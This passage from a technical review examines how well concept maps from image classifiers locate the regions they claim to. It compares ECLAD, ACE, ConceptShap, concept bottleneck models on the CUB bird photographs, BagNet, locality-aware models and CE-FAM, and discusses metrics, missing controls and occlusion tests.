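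Even a mask that covers the whole signal gets 0.5 on the new score, though, because a share $a$ of its area lies on the square and $1 - a$ on the absence of the square, and the score averages the two. On the task of telling squares from circles, the time-series version of ECLAD scored 0.72 on average, CENDRe 0.60 and an older method, MultiVISION, 0.45, which is slightly worse than marking the whole signal. The comparison also favours ECLAD a little, because the researchers reported its results with whichever number of concepts gave the highest score, while CENDRe set the number automatically.

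### Rivals with borrowed masks

ACE and ConceptShap were not designed to produce the masks needed for the ECLAD validation, so the researchers adapted both methods. For ACE, they cut each image into patches, tested every patch for every concept, and joined the patches that passed. For ConceptShap, they enlarged the grid of concept scores and thresholded it at the mean. This threshold can produce large masks, which could badly hurt ConceptShap's results because the association distance increases with every wrongly marked pixel.

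ACE also worked from far fewer pictures than ECLAD. The researchers did not neglect the rival methods. They kept the settings that ACE's inventors had used, but for ConceptShap they tried values from 0.1 down to a ten-billionth to find settings that worked. Still, ConceptShap came out ahead in its inventors' test but behind in this one, and a comparison by people with no stake in any of the methods would be more convincing.

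### Controls for colour, position and training

A high score shows that a mask fits a known region, but the fit may have little to do with what the network learned. Three simple controls would help test this: running the method on an untrained network, clustering the pixels by colour, and marking a fixed box in the middle of every picture. Posada-Moreno and colleagues ran none of these controls and compared ECLAD only with ACE and ConceptShap.

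Colour is the most obvious concern. In isA, every letter is blue and every background grey, so sorting the pixels into two colours would outline the letters almost perfectly without any network. The green B in AB would be nearly as easy to outline. ACE, whose patch borders depend only on the colours and positions of pixels, matched ECLAD on location. So a good location score on these pictures is weak evidence that the position came from the network's activations.

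Clustering by colour would not separate the classes in some collections. The C and the O have the same foil texture, and the large and small B are the same blue, so each pair would end up in one cluster. Separate concepts for the two letters in a pair are therefore better evidence of learning than accurate outlines. However, the location score may not reward separate concepts, because a single concept that covers both letters can match each of them perfectly if the calculation skips pictures with empty masks.

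An untrained network is a stricter control than colour because it uses the same layers, upsampling and clustering as the trained network and lacks only the training. Filters with random weights still respond differently to green paint and cork, so ECLAD would probably find some of the letters even without training. The difference between the trained and untrained scores measures the effect of training.

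The fixed box tests whether a high score could come just from objects being large or central. A box 112 pixels wide in the middle of a 224-pixel picture has an IoU of 0.80 with a centred square 100 pixels wide. If the square can be anywhere in the picture, the average IoU is still about 0.35. The IoU with a pinhole ten pixels wide can't exceed 0.01. An IoU of 0.35 is therefore unimpressive for a large object, though it would be very good for a pinhole.

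Wang and colleagues trained their classifiers on the 20 channels that contributed most to a concept and, as a control, on 20 channels chosen at random. The classifiers trained on the top channels located objects better by both IoU and recall, which supports this way of selecting channels. Both sets of channels came from the same trained network, so the comparison doesn't show what training contributed.

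The concept for the gap in the C is the hardest result to explain by colour, because the gap has the same cork texture as the rest of the background and colour clustering could not separate the two. An untrained network might separate them, because receptive fields centred on the gap include the strokes around it. Running ECLAD with the same settings on an untrained ResNet-18 would show whether the network had to learn this concept.

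## How well concept maps match annotated parts in photographs

Photographs, unlike generated pictures, rarely come with exact masks, so many researchers test concept maps on a collection of bird photographs in which people have marked the position of each body part. Networks trained on these photographs can predict very accurately whether a bird has grey legs even when their maps for "grey leg" miss the legs.

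### Concept bottleneck models and the CUB birds

A concept bottleneck model is a network that scores named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores. Such a model might recognise a species of warbler from high scores for "yellow belly" and "striped wing". Somebody who sees that the belly is white can lower the score for "yellow belly" and have the model predict the species again. This correction only makes sense if the score depends on the belly.

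The standard test for these models is CUB-200-2011 (Caltech-UCSD Birds), with 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one online worker recorded which of 312 attributes the bird had and how certain they were. The dataset also gives a point for each of 15 body parts but no outlines, so most tests check whether a concept map has high values near the right point.

Most studies use a simplified version with 112 concepts, in which every photograph of a species gets the same labels, decided by majority vote. A bird whose legs are hidden behind a branch still has the label "black leg" if its species usually does. If most photographs of a species show males, the females are labelled with the males' colours. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these class-level labels agree with the workers' labels for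 about 82 per cent of pairs of photograph and concept. Keeping only the answers that workers were most certain about raised this only to 84 per cent.

### Maps that cover the whole bird

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which adds concepts to an existing classifier. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CUB and averaged its last activation map over the grid. To get a vector for each concept, they trained a linear classifier on 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without. A final layer then predicted the species from the concept scores. The model classified 59.1 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 75.4 per cent for the network without the bottleneck.

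Each concept was located by applying its vector at every grid position and enlarging the resulting map, much as Zhou and colleagues did for classes. In a picture of a white-breasted nuthatch, the map for "grey leg" covered the bird's entire body. In another, the map for "blue crown" highlighted an area around the leg.

Aysel and colleagues measured location accuracy for the 89 concepts they could match to one of 12 body parts. For each concept, they marked the highest-scoring pixels, covering α/12 of the picture, and counted a hit if the centre of the body part fell inside the marked region. With α = 1, the region is about as large as a typical part. The location score is the percentage of hits among the one, three or five most important concepts for each prediction. They ranked importance in three ways, so there are nine scores for each α.

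| α | Share of the picture marked | Location scores | Expected from a random region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 | 10.8 to 14.9% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 29.6 to 39.2% | 25% |
| 6 | 1/2 | 50.8 to 59.0% | 50% |

The last column is calculated from the areas and isn't in the paper. A randomly placed region that covers a quarter of the picture contains any given point a quarter of the time. The maps did only slightly better than random placement. Photographers tend to put the bird near the middle of the picture, so a fixed box in the centre would probably have beaten random placement too.

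The top concept was often absent from the test pictures, but this explains little of the maps' poor match with annotated parts. A map for "white throat" should not be expected to mark a black throat, and the formula for the location score does not exclude such cases. When the researchers ranked concepts by their contribution to the prediction, the top concept was present in only 49.3 per cent of the test pictures. When they ranked concepts by score alone, the top concept was present in 84.3 per cent, but the location score at α = 1 was still only 14.9 per cent, compared with 13.3 per cent under the first ranking.

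The coarse grid may explain some of the misses. If the pictures were 224 pixels wide, as is usual for ResNet-18, the region at α = 1 covers about four grid cells, and ordinary upsampling shifts the map by half a cell, so a small part could easily fall just outside the region. This shift matters much less at α = 6, where the region fills half the picture, yet even in the best result there, 41 per cent of the parts fall outside.

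Aysel and colleagues mainly blame correlations between concepts for the mismatch between their maps and the annotated parts. They also concede that the maps may not capture where a concept is, because the model was never designed to produce them. Their benchmark therefore can't show whether the network relies on the wrong part of the bird or the map inaccurately shows which part it relies on.

### One network trained with two sets of labels

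Saralajew and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by using BagNet-33, a network in which each position in the last activation map depends on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. Their model scores every concept at every position and uses each concept's highest score as its score for the whole picture. Each concept score therefore depends only on one known patch. They also placed each score at the centre of its receptive field, which avoids the half-cell shift.

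This model was trained once with class-level labels and once with the workers' labels for each photograph. Neither version used the positions of the parts in training. A concept counted as correctly located if its peak was within about 34 pixels of the matching part, in photographs 224 pixels wide.

| Region | Class-level labels | Labels per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
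| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7 per cent of the picture, so a peak at a random position would hit a part at most 7 per cent of the time. With class-level labels, the peaks hit tails and legs less often than that. They must systematically fall elsewhere, and the example patches show that they are often on the head.

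A concept map for "black leg" can highlight a bird's head because the labels are assigned by species. Every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, so any feature that identifies the species predicts all of them. The head identifies the species well and can predict "black leg" even when the legs are out of sight, so training doesn't favor the legs. If each photograph is labeled separately, "black leg" can be absent in one picture of a species and present in another, and the head predicts it less reliably.

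A stricter test used pairs of concepts that share a description but belong to different parts, such as "yellow crown" and "yellow belly". It measured how often the peak for one concept was closer to its own part than to the other. The score was 0.519 with class-level labels and 0.569 with labels for each photograph, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The first score is consistent with finding 80 per cent of heads, because a model that always marks the head would produce both results. Its peak would be closer to the right part for "yellow crown" and closer to the wrong part for "yellow belly". If the test counts both concepts in each pair equally, any fixed spot on the bird scores exactly 0.5. The second score, 0.569, is better, but a model that often told a yellow crown from a yellow belly by position would score far higher.

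The model trained on class-level labels located concepts less well than the model trained on the workers' own labels, but it scored higher on detecting them. Judged against the workers' labels, its accuracy was 80.0 per cent, compared with 74.8 per cent for the other model. Choosing between the two by accuracy would therefore favour the model that mistakes heads for legs. Accuracy is a crude measure here because a detector can do well on rare concepts by usually answering "absent".

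The location test included only concepts that were present and that the model had detected, so it did not measure false alarms. The two models were also not tested on exactly the same cases. These limitations are unlikely to explain the rise from 18 to 46 per cent on the body.

### Blurring the part

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part that each concept refers to and measured how much the concept's score fell, as in the occlusion tests for single pictures. For the BagNet model with class-level labels, the results agreed with the maps. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring the other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

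The same test works on models without usable maps. The researchers applied it to a concept embedding model (CEM), a kind of bottleneck model that passes both a score and a short vector for each concept to the final classifier. On a scale from 0 to 1, blurring the right part lowered the concept's score by 0.034, and blurring an unrelated part lowered it by 0.031. Blurring the right part also changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases, so the blur was enough to affect the network's prediction, but the concept scores did not reflect the change.

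If someone covers a bird's wing in a photograph, this model's predicted species could change while its score for "striped wing" stays almost the same.

### Training a model to use the right region

If ordinary training doesn't make a model use the right part, researchers can add location to the training objective. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this without human labels for the concepts. The method cuts each picture into patches and uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to estimate which concepts suit each patch. These estimates help the model learn a typical activation vector, or prototype, for each concept. An extra term in the training objective rewards the model when a concept's score comes from positions that resemble its prototype.

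The new model was compared with two earlier models that also work without human concept labels. People marked the relevant parts in a sample of pictures with points and boxes, and the concept maps were made with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that weights and adds up channels. The table compares the new model with LfCBM, the better of the two earlier models at locating concepts.

| Pictures | Model | Point inside the marked region | Share of the box marked | IoU | Estimated precision |
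|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | LfCBM | 65% | 38% | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| CUB birds | Locality-aware | 72% | 51% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet animals | LfCBM | 57% | 41% | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet animals | Locality-aware | 82% | 70% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Stanford Cars | LfCBM | 38% | 27% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Stanford Cars | Locality-aware | 72% | 53% | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The paper doesn't report precision, but it can be estimated from the IoU and the share of the box marked:

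$$\frac{1}{\text{precision}} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} - \frac{1}{\text{share of box marked}} + 1$$

This calculation is exact for a single picture but only approximate for averages. It suggests that the new model's maps for birds and animals cover more of each part largely because they highlight a larger area, which also makes them more likely to contain the marked point. The improvement on cars is more convincing because the estimated precision rises with coverage.

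These scores have a further weakness. The quantity that the extra training term shapes is

$$V_{k,ij} = \sum_{d} F_{ijd}\, \overline{g}_{kd}$$

where $F_{ijd}$ is the activation of channel $d$ at a grid position and $\overline{g}_{kd}$ is the average gradient of concept $k$'s score for that channel. Apart from scaling and the removal of negative values, this is the formula for a Grad-CAM map. Jeon and colleagues therefore trained the model to produce good maps of the kind that they then scored. The maps could improve without the concept scores depending much more on the right pixels, because each grid position can take in information from far away.

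The deletion test avoids this problem because it doesn't use a map. It sets all the pixels in a concept's box to zero and measures how much of the concept's score remains. On CUB, 79 per cent of the score remained for the locality-aware model, compared with 87 per cent for LfCBM and 90 per cent for the other baseline, VLG-CBM. The locality-aware model also kept the least of its score on the animal, car and skin disease images.

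A remaining score of 79 per cent understates the effect of deletion because of the scale. The researchers converted each raw score to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function, which turns a raw score of 0 into 0.5. Their figures imply that the average score on CUB was about 0.85 before deletion. If a raw score of 0 means no evidence either way, a concept that lost all its evidence would still keep 0.5 out of 0.85, or 59 per cent. By that standard, the locality-aware model lost about half of what it could lose, LfCBM a little under a third and VLG-CBM just over a fifth.

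The training made concept scores depend more on the right region, though much of the evidence still seems to come from elsewhere. Jeon and colleagues didn't report blacking out boxes of the same size in other places, as Saralajew and colleagues did with blurring, so some of the drop in scores may come from the black box itself. But the baselines were tested with the same black boxes, so the difference between the models is more reliable than any single figure.

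### Parts and whole objects

Body parts are small, and networks rarely have to classify them, so whole objects should be easier to locate, especially those the network learned to classify. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) measured how well both can be located. Its method attaches a small network to a classifier and trains it to reproduce CLIP's embedding of the image. A concept's score is the similarity between this reproduced embedding and CLIP's text embedding of the concept's name. The gradients of the score provide the channel weights for the concept's map.

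To avoid choosing one cut-off, they marked the top 1 per cent of pixels, the top 2 per cent and so on, calculated the IoU with the annotated region each time, and took the area under the resulting curve. Large regions get a high area even from a random map, so they rescaled it:

$$\mathrm{NRA} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ideal}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

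NRA stands for normalized region accuracy. For a part that covers a tenth of the picture, an ideal map has an area of about 0.28 and a random one about 0.08. A map with an area of 0.18, halfway between the two, would get an NRA of about 0.5. Kuroki and Yamasaki count a hit when the NRA is above 0.5, and the hit rate is the share of annotated examples that are hits.

| ResNet-50, hit rate | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
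|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRODEN, best of four maps | 44% | 19% | 26% | 11% |
| BRODEN, the method's own choice | 30% | 11% | 15% | 4% |
| ImageNet-S | 74% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The method produces one map from each of four layers. For the first row, the researchers used the annotations to pick the most accurate of the four, which a user could not do with a new, unannotated picture. The second row is closer to what a user would get, and its maps for parts succeeded about one time in nine. An older method that uses a single channel per concept did better on colours, with a hit rate of 27 per cent when the best of its four maps was also selected.

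ImageNet-S adds outlines to ImageNet pictures, and the concepts in this test were the names of the ImageNet classes that ResNet-50 had been trained to recognise. A hit rate of 74 per cent for "goldfinch" therefore doesn't imply similar accuracy for "goldfinch's beak". The two tests differ in their pictures, the size of the regions and the network's training, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone.

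A hit rate includes every annotated example, even those where the method did not detect the concept, so a low rate for parts may reflect poor detection as well as poor localization.

Concept maps from networks other than CNNs also match annotated parts only modestly. *CFM*, which finds concepts in the patches of a CLIP transformer, reaches an IoU of 44.3 per cent on pictures with annotated parts and 44.5 per cent on everyday scenes, clearly better than the methods it was compared with. The IoU is measured between a concept's active region and the annotated part it matches best. This is easier than finding a part named in advance, since a concept that always marks the head gets full credit as a head concept. The scores can't be compared directly with the hit rates for CNNs.

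### Whether the failure lies in the model or the map

A map could mark the wrong part of a bird for four reasons: the labels don't vary within a species, some features always occur together, the grid is too coarse for the part, or the map doesn't accurately represent the network. The audit by Saralajew and colleagues distinguishes these causes better than the other studies do.

The researchers kept the network the same and changed the labels, so the labels are a cause in their own right. Aysel and colleagues used the same 112 concepts. If they also used the usual class-level labels, those labels likewise favored concept vectors that respond to any sign of the species.

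The grid can't explain the head bias in the audit, because BagNet's grid positions are 8 pixels apart and a peak could be 34 pixels off and still count. Under some measures, even a 7 by 7 grid is less of a handicap than it seems. If an object 10 pixels square lies inside one grid cell of a 224-pixel picture and the map marks exactly that cell, the NRA would be about 0.65, which counts as a hit even though the cell has about ten times the object's area. A method that often found the right cell would therefore have a much higher hit rate for parts than those reported.

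Wide receptive fields matter more than coarse grids. Saralajew and colleagues trained several networks on class-level labels, froze their concept scores, and tested how well a linear classifier could recognise species from those scores.

| Network | Patch behind each position | Concept accuracy | Species recognised from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72% |
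| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Classifiers that received the workers' own labels for each photograph recognised at most 37.5 per cent of the birds, so ResNet-50's concept scores contain much more information about the species than the labels do. Some of the extra information may be legitimate, because a graded score can capture a shade of yellow that a yes-or-no label misses. But most of it disappears when each score has to come from a small patch, which suggests that ResNet-50 uses the rest of the bird or its surroundings. The networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean test of patch size. The smallest patches also have too few pixels, at 9, to show the shape of a wing.

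None of these experiments separates features that always occur together. Labelling each photograph individually doesn't break the link between a yellow crown and a yellow belly in a species that has both. This link may be one reason why the stricter test gave only 0.569 and why legs remained hard to find, though noisy labels and the small size of legs could also have contributed. Separating these explanations would require pictures in which the parts vary independently, as the shapes and colours do in Nicolson and colleagues' generated images.

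In the BagNet experiments, the failure lies in the model. When the score for a wing concept comes from a patch on the head, the network used only that patch, and the map shows this correctly. For ordinary bottleneck models, the best evidence comes from tests that don't involve maps. The concept embedding model barely responded to blurring, and the baselines in the deletion test kept most of their scores. Saralajew and colleagues also cite Raman and colleagues (2025), who found that masking either the relevant region or an irrelevant one changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. Removing one wing could have little effect because the other is still visible, but this can't explain the results for the bill or the tail, since a bird has only one of each.

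The question is still open for the ResNet-18 benchmark. The map for "grey leg" divides the concept's score correctly among the grid positions, but the activations at each position could depend on pixels almost anywhere in the picture. A map that covers the whole nuthatch might mean that the network uses the whole bird, or that information from the legs has spread across the grid. Blurring the legs and then the rest of the bird, and measuring the score each time, would help distinguish these explanations.
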